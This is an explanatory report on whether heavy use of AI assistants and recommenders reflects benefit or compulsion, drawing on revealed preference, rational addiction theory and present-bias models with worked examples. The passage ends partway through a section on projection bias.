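# Telling beneficial use from compulsive use of AI assistants and recommenders

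## Why heavy use does not show whether a product benefits its user

People often return to a product because it serves them, but they also overuse things, and both can produce the same usage records. This problem affects AI assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which answer questions and hold conversations in ordinary language. It also affects recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or songs a person sees next on services such as YouTube and Instagram. The companies behind these products record how people use them and adjust the software in response, usually assuming that people come back to what serves them.

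Ruth and Daniel are two hypothetical users of the same assistant. Both talk with it about history from ten in the evening until midnight, every night. Ruth is retired, gets up late and plans her evenings this way because she likes arguing about the Roman Republic. When she looks back on a month of these conversations, she is glad she had them. Daniel has to be up at six. Each night he means to ask one question and stop after ten minutes, but he is still typing at midnight, and by morning he wishes he had gone to bed earlier.

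The company's log records the start and length of each session, the number of messages and any ratings the user gave. Ruth's and Daniel's records are identical. Their ratings match because Daniel enjoys the answers as much as Ruth does, though he regrets how he spent the evening. Judged by engagement, which is measured behaviour on a product (clicks, messages, session length, return visits), the assistant succeeds equally with both. But Ruth's use is welfare-enhancing, meaning that it leaves her better off by a stated standard, here her own settled judgement. Daniel's use is compulsive, meaning that he uses the assistant more than he would choose in advance or endorse on reflection, because his self-control fails.

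Many people could be in either position. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users by late October. These are the companies' own counts, and they are rough because one person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once. *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (Radar Digital, 2026) raises this problem about the ChatGPT figure. Even an exact count would not show how many of those users are like Ruth.

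### What choices reveal

Revealed preference is the assumption that people's choices show what they want. If a shopper takes a pear when she could have had an apple for the same price, an economist infers that she prefers pears and expects her to take the pear again when offered the same choice. The American economist Paul Samuelson proposed the approach in 1938 as a way to study demand without measuring anyone's pleasure.

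It is reasonable to start by assuming that people's choices show what benefits them. People give something up when they make a choice but almost nothing when they answer a survey, and they usually know their own circumstances better than an economist or a regulator does. The assumption also puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to overrule people's choices for their own good.

Engineers rely on the same assumption, largely because a service with a billion users can record every click but cannot interview everyone. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) describe how platforms use click rates and dwell time (how long a person stays on an item) to estimate what users want. They argue that most models of this kind rest on a mistake, and give the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The guest may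 love chips, or may want the host to move the bowl away but would keep eating if it were refilled. A host who considers only how much was eaten refills the bowl in both cases, which would be safe if the bowl held salad but may not be what a guest eating chips wants.

The host in this story means well. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a platform whose staff wanted only to make users happy would make the same mistake if they inferred happiness from behaviour. Companies that sell advertising profit from long sessions, but changing their incentives would not be enough to prevent the mistake. Counting chips also does not show how many users resemble the reluctant guest.

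Daniel's choices reveal two conflicting preferences. At nine o'clock he decides to spend ten minutes, and at ten past ten he decides to go on. The log contains only the later decision, and revealed preference alone does not explain why that one should count and the earlier one should not. An economist might reply that the later choice is better evidence of what Daniel wants because he gave up sleep for it, while an intention requires no sacrifice. This has some merit, since people make plenty of resolutions they do not much care about. The reply would be weaker if Daniel had also given something up to help himself keep his resolution.

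A subscription doesn't settle the matter either, because it shows that access is worth something to the buyer but not whether the last hour of use is. ChatGPT now has more than 100 million paying users or business seats, according to Faisal, and a monthly fee looks like a more considered choice than one more message at midnight. But Daniel might happily pay it because ten minutes a night with the assistant are worth the whole price to him, and the other 110 minutes could still be a loss.

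### How the software learns from its users

A recommender chooses from far more items than anyone could look through. A statistical model uses past behaviour to estimate how likely a user is to click or comment on a given item, and how long they would view it. The system combines these estimates into a score, puts the highest-scoring items first and records what the user does. The new records go into the next round of training. Engineers also run A/B tests, in which a random share of users gets a changed version of the product while the rest keep the old one. They usually keep the version that does better on the chosen measures.

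The system can keep Daniel up at night without anyone deciding that it should. If sessions tend to run long after a certain sort of video, the model learns to predict long sessions from it, and the system ranks it higher. Ruth's long sessions raise the model's estimates just as Daniel's do.

An assistant is built around a language model, a program first trained on a very large body of writing to continue text. At that stage it is poor at conversation, so developers ask people to compare two responses to the same request and mark the better one. They train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the assistant so that its responses score well under that model. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons can provide more ratings. "User approval" here means all such ratings and comparisons, which people usually give right after an exchange.

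Approval is in one respect a better guide than clicks, because the person has stopped to judge, but the judgement normally covers a single response. Daniel can approve of forty responses in a row and still regret the two hours he spent on them, and he has no button for rating the two hours. If developers tune an assistant on approval alone, its answers could therefore keep improving without anyone finding out whether users' time was well spent.

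Companies also cite engagement when they describe their products' success to the public. In *Q1 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) told investors that people "love" Google's AI search features and are "coming back to Search more". OpenAI reported in a post about its growth that people spend four times as much total time with ChatGPT as with the next largest AI app. These statements show how easily companies conflate liking a product with returning to it, though they don't show that either company trains its models to raise these numbers. Time spent is especially hard to interpret for an assistant, because a good answer can end the conversation. Someone who fixes a spreadsheet in two minutes has probably been served better than someone who needed thirty.

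### Habits, lapses and limits

Six months after signing up, ChatGPT users send about 50 per cent more messages a day and use it for nearly twice as many kinds of work, according to an OpenAI post that TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026) summarised. OpenAI, quoted by CTV News, attributes the rise to people using the technology "more deeply" as they gain confidence in it. This is plausible and fits the wider range of tasks, but several other things could produce the same rise.

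Heavy use can result from habit formation. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on social media, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) define this as a process in which using a product now increases later use, and cutting back now reduces it. Habits can form whether or not the activity benefits the person, as with playing the piano and smoking. Some economists hold that even an addiction can follow from a consistent plan, in which a person foresees the habit and accepts it.

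Another is a self-control problem, which Allcott and colleagues describe as intending to use less in the future and then failing to follow through. Economists call the underlying pattern time inconsistency, which means choosing differently in the moment than one would have chosen in advance, despite having no new information. If Daniel had sat down for ten minutes, learned that the assistant could help him with a tax letter due the next morning, and stayed until midnight to finish it, he would have broken his plan for a good reason, and his behaviour would not be inconsistent. His ordinary nights are different because at ten past ten he knows nothing that he did not know at nine. Economists disagree about whether the cause is temptation, cues such as notifications or giving too much weight to the present.

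The average may also have risen for more mundane reasons. The program may have improved over the six months. People who found little use for it may also have quit early, leaving users at month six who were keener from the start. That would raise the average even if no individual had changed.

Confidence, habit, weak self-control and the departure of casual users all predict a rising count of messages, so the count alone cannot show which explanation is right. This is a problem of identification. Data identify one explanation when the others would have produced different data, so researchers need a further observation for which the explanations predict different results.

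A commitment device, which is a restriction people place on their own later choices, such as a daily screen time limit, can turn an intention into a choice that others can observe. If Ruth and Daniel were offered a lock that closes the assistant at ten past ten, Ruth would have no use for it, but Daniel might pay for it. Even a strict believer in revealed preference should then count his nine o'clock intention to stop, because he paid to act on it. An observer would learn less if he refused, since he may be content with his evenings after all, or he may believe, as he does every night, that this time he will stop by himself.

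### Heavy, habitual, compulsive and addicted

Heavy use, habit, compulsion and addiction are different conditions, though people debating technology in public often treat them as degrees of roughly the same one.

Heavy use refers only to how much someone uses a product. Suppose a doctoral student uses an assistant for nine hours a day in the two weeks before a deadline, then hardly opens it for a month. She was a very heavy user during those two weeks, but she formed no habit because they didn't increase her desire to use the assistant.

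In habitual use, past use has increased the desire for more. A man who practises Italian with an assistant over breakfast misses it when he skips a day, though after a month's holiday he might find that the desire has faded. This habit involves no lapse of self-control, since he would choose the same practice in advance and does not want to lose the habit.

Use is compulsive when a failure of self-control takes it past what the person would choose in advance or endorse on reflection. Someone who watches videos for half an hour past her intended bedtime three nights a week, and would rather not, is using them compulsively. She does not have a clinical addiction if she still sleeps enough, does her job and considers the habit a minor annoyance, because clinical definitions also require distress or impaired functioning. Researchers try to measure these with symptom questionnaires.

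Compulsive use can also take up little time. A driver who can't stop glancing at a chatbot's messages while driving may use it for only five minutes a day. Ranking users by time spent would put the doctoral student at the top and the driver near the bottom, even though the driver is the one using it compulsively.

Economists often use the word "addiction" more loosely than clinicians do. Allcott and colleagues treat habit formation and self-control problems as the two hallmarks of addiction and do not require distress or impairment. Their "digital addiction" is close to what this report calls compulsive use, when that use is driven by habit. An economist's estimate of "addiction" on a platform is therefore not an estimate of how many users a doctor would diagnose.

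### What the evidence would have to separate

Suppose a company optimises its assistant for satisfaction instead of time spent. If it collects satisfaction scores one response at a time, higher scores would not be enough to show that the assistant meets people's preferences and does not exploit their lapses, because Ruth and Daniel give the same scores. The evidence has to be something on which the two differ, such as what they intended at nine o'clock, whether they would want the lock, what they think of the evening a week later, or perhaps how they would fare during a month without the assistant.

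Each of these is open to objection. People misreport their intentions or forget them. A month without the product may be unpleasant both for someone who benefits from it and for someone who uses it compulsively. Regret the next morning might reflect a passing mood, or a feeling that one ought to disapprove of evenings on a screen. Someone also has to decide whether to judge Daniel's welfare by his view when he made the plan, when he was enjoying himself at eleven, or when his alarm went off at six.

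A company can harm users by removing an engaging feature or by keeping it. Allcott and colleagues raise the possibility of rules against design features that amplify self-control problems, but say a key challenge is telling addictive features from those that are "simply engaging". Many features may be both, depending on the user. If an assistant ends each response with an interesting follow-up question, Ruth gets the conversation she wanted, but Daniel gets a reason to stay for one more exchange. If the company removes the question, Daniel may get to bed earlier, but Ruth loses something she values. If the company keeps it because of high engagement and ratings, it is relying on two measures, neither of which distinguishes Ruth's use from Daniel's.

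## Rational addiction: habit as a consistent plan

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), the economists Becker and Murphy set out what became a standard economic account of how someone could become addicted on purpose. They argued that even strong addictions are usually rational, in the narrow sense that the person has stable preferences, foresees the effects of her choices and follows the plan that gives her the most utility over her lifetime, where utility measures how well off she is by her own preferences. Such a person may still be unhappy, and she may care little about the distant future. Becker and Murphy applied the idea to work, music, television and other people as well as to heroin, so it extends easily to an assistant that someone opens every night.

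### The stock of past use

At each moment the person chooses how much of the product to use, c, and how much of everything else to buy, y. Her utility at that moment also depends on a habit stock, S, which sums up her past use:

u = u(y, c, S)

The stock grows with use and fades with time:

dS/dt = c − δS

Here dS/dt is the rate at which the stock changes, and δ is the rate at which the effects of past use wear off. If the stock is 100 units and δ is 0.2 a year, the stock fades at 20 units a year, so she has to use 20 units a year to keep it level.

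For a smoker, a large stock means years of damage, which lower her utility however much she smokes today. It also makes her miss cigarettes more when she goes without, so the next one is worth more to her. Becker and Murphy call a habit harmful if a larger stock lowers utility or earnings, and beneficial if it raises them, as jogging might.

She chooses the path of use that maximises her lifetime utility within her budget, discounting the future at a rate σ. She compares the gain from another unit with its "full price", which is the market price plus the money value of any later harm to her, or minus that of any later benefit. The full price of a cigarette is therefore higher than its price in the shop, and the full price of a run in the park may be below zero.

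A larger stock therefore affects her choice in two opposing ways. It makes use more rewarding now, but it can also raise the full price, because further harm hurts more when she has already done herself a lot of it. Use rises with the stock only if the extra reward outweighs the extra harm. When utility and earnings are quadratic, the condition is

(σ + 2δ) × α_cS > −α_SS

where α_cS is the amount by which an extra unit of stock raises the gain from one more unit of use, and −α_SS measures how quickly the harm from an extra unit of stock grows as the stock gets larger. Economists call this condition adjacent complementarity. Becker and Murphy call a person who meets it potentially addicted, so potential addiction in their sense is simply habit formation.

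The condition is easier to meet when a person is impatient (a high σ), because they give less weight to future harm, or when the stock fades quickly. The same product can therefore be addictive for one person and not for another.

### A harmful habit worth taking up

A case with two days and no discounting shows why someone who foresaw all this might start anyway. Using the product today gives 10 units of utility and takes away 4 tomorrow. It also raises the gain from using it tomorrow from 10 units to 13.

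| Plan | Today | Tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Use today only | 10 | −4 | 6 |
| Wait until tomorrow | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Use on both days | 10 | 13 − 4 = 9 | 19 |

A consistent planner uses the product on both days. The habit is harmful, since she gets 9 from the product on the second day where a newcomer would get 10, but the 10 she gets on the first day more than makes up for that. If someone stopped her on the second day, she would drop from 9 to −4. Becker and Murphy respond similarly to critics who object that real addicts are often miserable. They reply that many people become addicted because a divorce or a death has made them unhappy, and that these people would be even unhappier without the drug.

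If a person's use follows a plan like this one, a tax or time limit that keeps her from starting makes her worse off by her own standard, leaving her with 10 instead of 19. Harm to others, such as second-hand smoke, could still justify the tax, but the habit alone is no reason to intervene.

That conclusion depends on her knowing the 4 and the 13 in advance. It also takes as given whatever weight she puts on tomorrow. Becker and Murphy's definition of rationality includes someone who ignores the future entirely, and they ask whether such a person should be called rational. They answer in part that old people, for example, have good reason to discount the future heavily because they have few years left. But a young person who doesn't think about next year still counts as rational, and the model provides no grounds for overruling her.

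### Prices, thresholds and quitting

Near a steady state, where use exactly replaces what fades, the quadratic model gives a simple rule for use:

c = (δ + λ)S − λS*

S* is the steady-state stock, and λ depends on the person's preferences and on how strongly the habit builds. After a disturbance, her stock moves back towards S* if λ is negative and away from it if λ is positive.

Suppose δ is 0.2, λ is −0.1 and S* is 100, so that she uses 20 units a year. A permanent price rise then lowers S* to 80. Her use drops at once to 18 because the product is more expensive, but it doesn't drop further yet because her stock is still close to 100, which keeps her wanting the product. As the stock runs down, her use falls gradually to 16. The long-run response is twice the immediate one, so someone who measured only the first month would underestimate how much addicts respond to prices.

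An announced price rise should also reduce use before it takes effect. If use today is worth only 3 in the two-day case, the planner still uses on both days, since 3 + 13 − 4 = 12 beats the 10 she would get by waiting. If a fee of 14 is announced for tomorrow, using tomorrow is no longer worthwhile. Today's use alone would then bring her a benefit of 3 and a harm of 4, so she abstains today as well. A person who thought only about today would use today with or without the announcement. Gruber and Koszegi (2000), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, call this response to future prices the key empirical prediction of the theory.

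With a positive λ, the steady state becomes a threshold. If λ is 0.02, with S* at 100 and δ at 0.2 as before, the rule becomes c = 0.22S − 2. At a stock of 100, she uses 20 units and 20 fade. At 150 she uses 31 while 30 fade, so the habit grows. At 50 she uses 9 while 10 fade, and the habit dies out. Few people stay near the threshold, and Becker and Murphy use this to explain why cigarette and cocaine users tend to be either heavy users or close to abstinent. A temporary shock can also have permanent effects. Their example is soldiers who took up heroin under the stress of Vietnam. Most stopped when they came home, but some had built up a large enough stock to continue.

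In the strongest addictions, present and future use reinforce each other so much that moderate use is never the best plan. Heavy use now is worthwhile if a person will use a lot later, but has little point if she will soon abstain. Once her stock of past use falls just below the threshold, she quits "cold turkey". Becker and Murphy conclude that abrupt quitting need not indicate a weak will, since she accepts a large loss now for a larger gain later.

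Becker and Murphy explain failed attempts to quit in a similar way. A smoker may try a clinic, then chewing gum, and go on smoking until she finds a method that makes stopping less painful. They compare smokers who say they want to quit but can't to single people who say they want to marry but can't. That comparison would fit almost any resolution that a person fails to keep.

### Cigarettes and milk

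There is good evidence that smokers respond to news about the future. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that, 11 years after the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking in 1964, Americans were smoking 34 per cent fewer cigarettes per head. Among men aged 21 to 24, the smoking rate fell by over a third between 1964 and 1975, although the illnesses were decades away. These declines are much weaker evidence that those who kept smoking had weighed the risks correctly, and Becker and Murphy allow that they may have been more short-sighted than those who quit.

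In *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994) tested the predictions that lower past prices and lower future prices each raise smoking now. Their results tended to support both, and they estimated that smoking responds almost twice as much to price in the long run as in the short run. They concluded that a higher cigarette tax would bring the US Treasury considerably less extra revenue in the long run than at first.

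The usual statistical test of the theory estimates how much this year's consumption varies with this year's price and with consumption last year and next year. A link with last year's consumption suggests a habit, while a link with next year's supposedly shows planning, since someone who expects to smoke heavily next year has a reason to smoke more now.

Auld and Grootendorst (2004), in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, ran this test on milk, eggs and oranges, which nobody considers addictive. All three appeared to be rationally addictive, and milk more so than cigarettes. Using simulated data, they found that the test is likely to give wrong results when consumption changes slowly from year to year, or when even a small part of the movement in prices is a response to demand. A country's milk drinking changes slowly, so next year's total resembles this year's, and in the test that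 resemblance looks like foresight.

Dragone and Raggi (2021), in *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, tried to defend the theory by testing whether people respond to next year's price, without including next year's consumption in the equation. Using the same Canadian data, they found clear evidence of this only for cigarettes. A higher price next year went with less smoking this year, with an estimated effect of −0.14 and a standard error (a measure of imprecision) of 0.015. The estimate for milk was larger, at 0.285, but its standard error was 0.169, so they could not rule out zero. The lack of a clear effect for milk may therefore be partly due to the data, since annual totals for one country are too few to give a precise answer. The cigarette result is more convincing, but it does not rule out self-control problems, because people who have them can also look ahead.

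### An addiction built in a laboratory

A deeper limitation of field data is that nobody knows what a smoker's best plan would be. In *Do Addicts Behave Rationally?*, Fehr and Zych (1998) avoided this problem by giving people an addiction whose costs and benefits the experimenters had set. They recruited 25 business students at the University of Vienna and paid them according to a version of Becker and Murphy's equations. In each of 30 periods, a student received 10 points, which she could save at 3 per cent interest or spend on unnamed "goods". Goods earned her money immediately but added to a stock that lowered her later earnings and shrank by only a tenth each period. Buying 18 units earned 9.2 Austrian schillings with no stock and 5.6 with a stock of 60.

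The students had a table showing what each purchase would earn at different levels of the stock, and they had to solve a set of exercises correctly before they could begin. They practised for half an hour, and the computer let them preview how a choice would affect their stock and savings before they confirmed it. They had no cravings to resist. Even so, they bought too much in almost every period, compared with the best plan still open to them after their earlier mistakes. On average they lost 27.9 per cent of what they could have earned, and they did not clearly improve in a second paid round.

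Fehr and Zych think the students misjudged costs that were small and spread over many periods, while the benefit was large and immediate. The excess shrank over the last ten periods, as fewer future costs remained to add up, which supports their explanation. Only five students deliberately started low and increased their purchases gradually, roughly as the best plan required, and they lost about half as much as the average.

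Students facing an unfamiliar puzzle for two hours may tell us little about smokers with twenty years' experience. But smokers don't have a table of future costs to consult, and Fehr and Zych see no reason why an addict should be better at this kind of calculation than a business student. If they are right, people can overuse a product without any struggle for self-control, because they miscalculate its costs. A tax on the product might then make its users better off even if they harm nobody else.

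### Regret without inconsistency

Becker and Murphy's planner knows from the start how the product will affect her, so she has nothing to regret. *Rational Addiction with Learning and Regret* (Orphanides and Zervos, 1995) drops that assumption. In its model, an addictive good harms some people more than others, and people can find out how susceptible they are only by using it. They start with a belief about their own risk and revise it correctly with experience.

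Suppose that one person in ten is susceptible. Trying the product is worth 10 to anyone, but it makes a susceptible person 50 worse off later, even if she stops straight away. Someone who knows only these odds expects a gain of 10 and a loss of 5, so she tries it. If she turns out to be susceptible, she ends up 40 worse off and regrets both the decision and her estimate of the risk, though she chose sensibly given what she knew. Had she put her own risk at 30 per cent, she would have expected a loss of 15 against the gain of 10 and stayed away. Orphanides and Zervos find that the people most likely to be drawn into a harmful addiction are susceptible people who believe it could not happen to them. An accurate warning could help such people, even though each of their choices is consistent.

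This would account for someone who wishes she had never signed up for an assistant, but not for Daniel, who after a month knows how his evenings end. If he learned from them as the theory requires, he would either stop planning to stay ten minutes or stop staying until midnight.

Like Ruth, a consistent planner has no use for a lock on the assistant. Becker and Murphy contrast their model on this point with theories in which rival selves compete for control and one makes commitments to weaken the other. A consistent planner might still pay for help with quitting, since a clinic might make stopping less painful.

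### Prediction and welfare

The Norwegian economist Ole Rogeberg, among the theory's harshest critics, called rational addiction theories unfalsifiable and "based on wildly inaccurate assumptions" in *Taking Absurd Theories Seriously* (Rogeberg, 2004). He also suggested that economists had mistaken displays of technical skill for science. He later explained the charge of unfalsifiability in a discussion on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog (Gelman, 2009). By changing the number of stocks and how they behave, a modeller can produce use that stays constant, rises, cycles or ends suddenly. Becker and Murphy's account of binge eating, for example, relies on a second stock, body weight, to turn steady overeating into a cycle of eating and dieting.

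Defenders in the same discussion replied that the theory had made a risky prediction that proved correct. They argued that before Becker and Murphy, no one had thought to check whether smokers cut down today because cigarettes will cost more next year. In their view, perfect foresight is a mathematical convenience, and attacking it misses the point. In an interview excerpted in *Kevin Murphy on rational addiction* (2009), Murphy described the framework as a way to work out how a "perfectly rational individual" would behave if smoking today raised the desire to smoke later.

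This is a fair defence of the price predictions, and Rogeberg largely accepted it. He conceded that the theory might predict some things well, but objected to using it to explain why people are addicted or to judge their welfare. A theory in which rubber balls try to relieve unpleasant internal pressure might predict their bounces well, he wrote, but we would learn nothing from it about their welfare. Gelman agreed that addicts look for a good price, and thought that people are probably addicted in different ways, with some wanting to quit and unable to. Many of the theory's contributors also seem to have doubts. Melberg and Røgeberg (2010), in *Rational addiction theory*, surveyed academics who had published in the field and found that most considered it a success but thought the empirical evidence weak.

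The two-day case shows why the welfare conclusion needs separate support. An economist who sees someone use the product on both days and assumes she is following a consistent plan has to infer that today's use does her less than 13 units of harm tomorrow, since otherwise she would have waited. Suppose the harm is really 30 and she never considered it. She ends up with 10 + 13 − 30 = −7, when waiting would have given her 10. Her usage record is the same as the planner's, so the economist would count her 17-unit loss as a gain.

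## Present bias, temptation and cues: how people come to use more than they planned

Daniel has had enough late nights to know how badly they affect him, and at nine o'clock he still plans to stop after ten minutes. He already knows how susceptible he is, and he isn't miscalculating like the students in Vienna. Economists and psychologists have proposed several other mechanisms that could keep him typing until midnight, and these call for different remedies.

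### Extra weight on the present

Present bias means giving immediate payoffs extra weight over all later ones. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, wrote it in the form that most economists now use. At time t, a person chooses as if to maximise

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …)

Here u is utility in each period and δ is an ordinary discount factor (Becker and Murphy use the same letter for the rate at which a habit fades). The extra factor β applies to everything after the present, so the weights are 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. A person with β equal to 1 plans consistently, but when β is below 1, the weight drops sharply between the current period and the next, whichever period is current. On Monday, Wednesday counts for δ times as much as Tuesday. On Tuesday, it counts for only βδ times as much, so the person wants to change Monday's plan even without learning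 anything new.

Suppose Daniel's β is 0.7 and his δ is 1, and a late session gives him 10 units of utility that night but takes away 12 the next day. At night he values the session at 10 − 0.7 × 12 = 1.6, so he goes ahead. The day before, both the gain and the loss are in the future, so he values it at 0.7 × (10 − 12) = −1.4 and plans not to have it. Ruth has a β of 1 and loses only 8 units because she has nothing to get up for, so she plans to have her session and does.

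A third user is impatient but not present-biased. He faces the same cost of 12 as Daniel, but his β is 1 and his δ is 0.7, so he discounts every day of delay at the same rate.

| User | Value of the session the day before | Value at night |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel (β = 0.7, cost 12) | −1.4 | 1.6 |
| Ruth (β = 1, cost 8) | 2 | 2 |
| Impatient but consistent (δ = 0.7, cost 12) | 1.12 | 1.6 |

All three have the session, but only Daniel planned not to. Staying up late is not always a lapse for him, though. If the harm from staying up is below 10, he plans the session and has it. If the harm is above about 14.3 (10 divided by 0.7), he stops even at night. His behaviour conflicts with his plans only when the harm is between those two figures.

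Laibson developed the model to study saving. He argued that people with present bias have a reason to hold assets they can't sell quickly, such as pensions and houses, so financial innovations that make money easier to access may leave them worse off.

### Users who foresee the lapse and users who don't

Whether Daniel would give up anything for a lock on the assistant depends on how he expects to behave. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, compare naive people, who don't foresee their own self-control problems, with sophisticated people, who do. The day before, a sophisticated Daniel would give up as much as 1.4 units for a lock, because he judges that the session would leave him that much worse off. A naive Daniel would give up nothing, since he expects to stop by himself. Without a lock, the sophisticated Daniel goes to bed no earlier than the naive one, because at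 night the session is still worth 1.6 units to him.

Awareness of present bias can even make things worse. O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine someone with a coupon for one film at a cinema that shows a better film each Saturday for four weeks. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 units to him. If his preferences are consistent, he waits for the last. If he has a β of one half, he counts any later film at half its value. A naive person with this β plans to wait for the last film, but in the third week he prefers 8 now to half of 13 and uses the coupon. A sophisticated person knows he would use the coupon in the third week, so in the second week he would prefer 5 now to half of 8. He foresees this too, so in the first week he prefers 3 now to half of 5 and uses the coupon then.

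The ranking reverses for unpleasant tasks. If the same person has to miss one of the four films to write a report, the naive version puts it off every week and misses the best film, while the sophisticated version foresees this and writes the report in the second week.

Using an addictive product is pleasant now, and giving it up is unpleasant now. In *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002) find that a sophisticated user, who foresees his own self-control problems, may give in today because he expects to give in tomorrow anyway, or may hold out today so that tomorrow will be easier. A naive user, who doesn't foresee them, typically keeps postponing the day he quits. They conclude that in realistic settings, self-control problems are a plausible cause of severe harm only when people are at least partly unaware of them.

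Many smokers seem unaware of how hard it will be to quit. Gruber and Koszegi cite figures showing that 56 per cent of American high school seniors who smoked said they would not be smoking in five years, but only 31 per cent of those who said so had stopped by then. Among students who smoked more than a pack a day, 74 per cent of those who expected to quit were smoking five years later, compared with 72 per cent of those who didn't expect to.

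Instead of paying for a lock, sophisticated users can impose a rule on themselves. *Addiction and Bright-line Rules* (Dong, 2025) models a present-biased person who treats one lapse as the end of all restraint. The threat of a full relapse gives her a reason to resist each small temptation, and in the model she can't keep her use low without such a rule. The rule works only if her past use has been low, and a single slip can set off a long period of heavy use. Someone who declines a lock may therefore already be controlling her use with a rule that others can't observe.

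Naive users won't buy a lock or make such a rule, so someone else would have to restrain them. *Private Paternalism the Commitment Puzzle and Model Free Equilibrium* (2018) considers whether employers do this for their workers, for instance through fixed hours and close supervision. An employer that cares about its reputation may have reason to help staff avoid procrastination, but a company that profits from long sessions has less reason to help Daniel stop.

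### A tax on behalf of the later self

Gruber and Koszegi added present bias (β) to Becker and Murphy's model of rational addiction and changed little else. They also devised a better test of whether smokers look ahead. Earlier studies had relied on next year's prices, but smokers could seldom have known those prices, because legislatures passed only eight of 160 state tax increases between 1973 and 1996 a year or more before they took effect.

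Gruber and Koszegi instead looked at the months between the passing of a tax and its start, when smokers could know that the price would rise but still paid the old one. They couldn't measure smoking from sales, because people stock up before a tax rises. After California announced in November 1988 that its tax would go up by 25 cents a pack in January, monthly sales jumped from 6.7 packs per person to 8.7 in December, then fell to about 6. They used American birth records instead, which since 1989 have stated whether each mother smoked and how much. This gave them about four million observations a year up to 1996. They compared smoking across states and months, allowing for lasting differences between states and for changes common to the whole country.

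The estimates imply that announcing a tax big enough to raise prices by 10 per cent reduced smoking by about 1.8 per cent before the tax took effect. Allowing for a separate trend in each state shrank the effect by about a fifth, but it remained statistically significant.

New mothers are an unusual group of smokers, and some may have been less willing to admit to smoking while a tax was in the news. Gruber and Koszegi found no extra anti-smoking advertising in Boston newspapers around two Massachusetts tax increases. But Rees-Jones and Rozema (2023), in *Price Isn't Everything*, showed that state cigarette tax increases tend to coincide with more media coverage of smoking, more anti-smoking spending and new restrictions on where people can smoke. Their evidence suggests that people respond substantially less to the tax itself once these are taken into account. They did not rerun the birth-record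 test, but its estimate could be too high for the same reason.

Even a precise estimate would not show that smokers are consistent, because present-biased people look ahead too. In the earlier example, using a product today is worth 3 to a person, does 4 units of harm tomorrow and raises the value of using it tomorrow from 10 to 13. With a β of 0.9, she uses it on both days, because 3 + 0.9 × (13 − 4) = 11.1 is more than the 9 she would get by waiting. If the seller announces a fee of 14 for tomorrow, she will not use the product then, so using it today is worth 3 − 0.9 × 4 = −0.6. She therefore abstains on both days, as the consistent planner does. Gruber and Koszegi hoped to distinguish present-biased smokers from consistent ones by comparing responses to price rises one and two months away, but their estimates were too imprecise.

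The two models lead to very different taxes. If smokers are consistent, the government should tax cigarettes only for the harm they do to others. If smokers are present-biased, there is also an internality, a cost that they impose on their later selves and neglect when choosing. Gruber and Koszegi estimated that each pack costs a smoker $30.45 in lost life. They assumed a β of 0.9 from one month to the next, so that smokers neglect a tenth of this, or about $3. The best tax is lower than that, because a sophisticated smoker already smokes a little less today to restrain her later selves. With δ set to 1, their formula is

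tax = (1 − β)H × [1 − (1 − d)(1 + k)] / [1 − (1 − d)(1 + (1 − β)k)]

where H is the harm per pack, d is the share of the habit stock that fades each month and k is the extra smoking that each additional unit of stock brings about. If d is 0.6 and k is 0.7, the tax is 3.045 × 0.32 / 0.572, or about $1.70 a pack. Other values gave taxes from $0.33 to $2.89. The lowest figure requires smoking to adjust very slowly after a price change, and in their data it adjusted faster than that, so they put the minimum at roughly a dollar. Federal and state taxes together then averaged 65 cents.

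This figure leaves out illness before death, and the tax would be higher for naive smokers. But Gruber and Koszegi chose a β that seemed modest instead of estimating it, and they calculated the tax for a single representative smoker. If some smokers are consistent planners, they would pay the same tax without having the self-control problem it is meant to correct.

Later tests for time inconsistency in smokers have had mixed results. *Cigarette Smoking, Pregnancy, Forward Looking Behavior and Dynamic Inconsistency* (2008) reports that the data "barely" reject consistency. In *Rational addiction and time-consistency*, Piccoli and Tiezzi (2021) could not reject consistency for Russian smokers, which is weaker evidence than a positive finding of consistency.

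In *Estimating Biases in Smoking Cessation*, Chaloupka, Levy and White (2019) compared how often smokers expected to abstain with how often they did. They asked 397 American smokers how much they would pay for the chance to earn money by not smoking in some future week. Someone who expects to earn a $50 reward half the time should value that chance at around $25, or a little more if she wants the reward as an incentive to abstain. Chaloupka and colleagues then offered such rewards and used saliva tests to check who had abstained. The smokers had overestimated their abstinence rate by nearly 40 percentage points, expecting more than double the true rate.

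On average, the smokers behaved as if their β were 0.67 but believed it was 0.85. In the late-session example, someone with these values would expect to stop, since 10 − 0.85 × 12 is −0.2, but would then carry on, since 10 − 0.67 × 12 is about 2. The estimates assume that the smokers misjudged their present bias. If they were instead optimistic about everything, the true gap between the two values would be smaller.

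### Mistakes about future tastes

People can also overuse a product because they wrongly predict what they will want later. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that people overestimate how much their future tastes will resemble their present ones. In a simple version of their model, a person's prediction is a weighted average of how she will feel and how she would feel if her tastes stayed as they are now.

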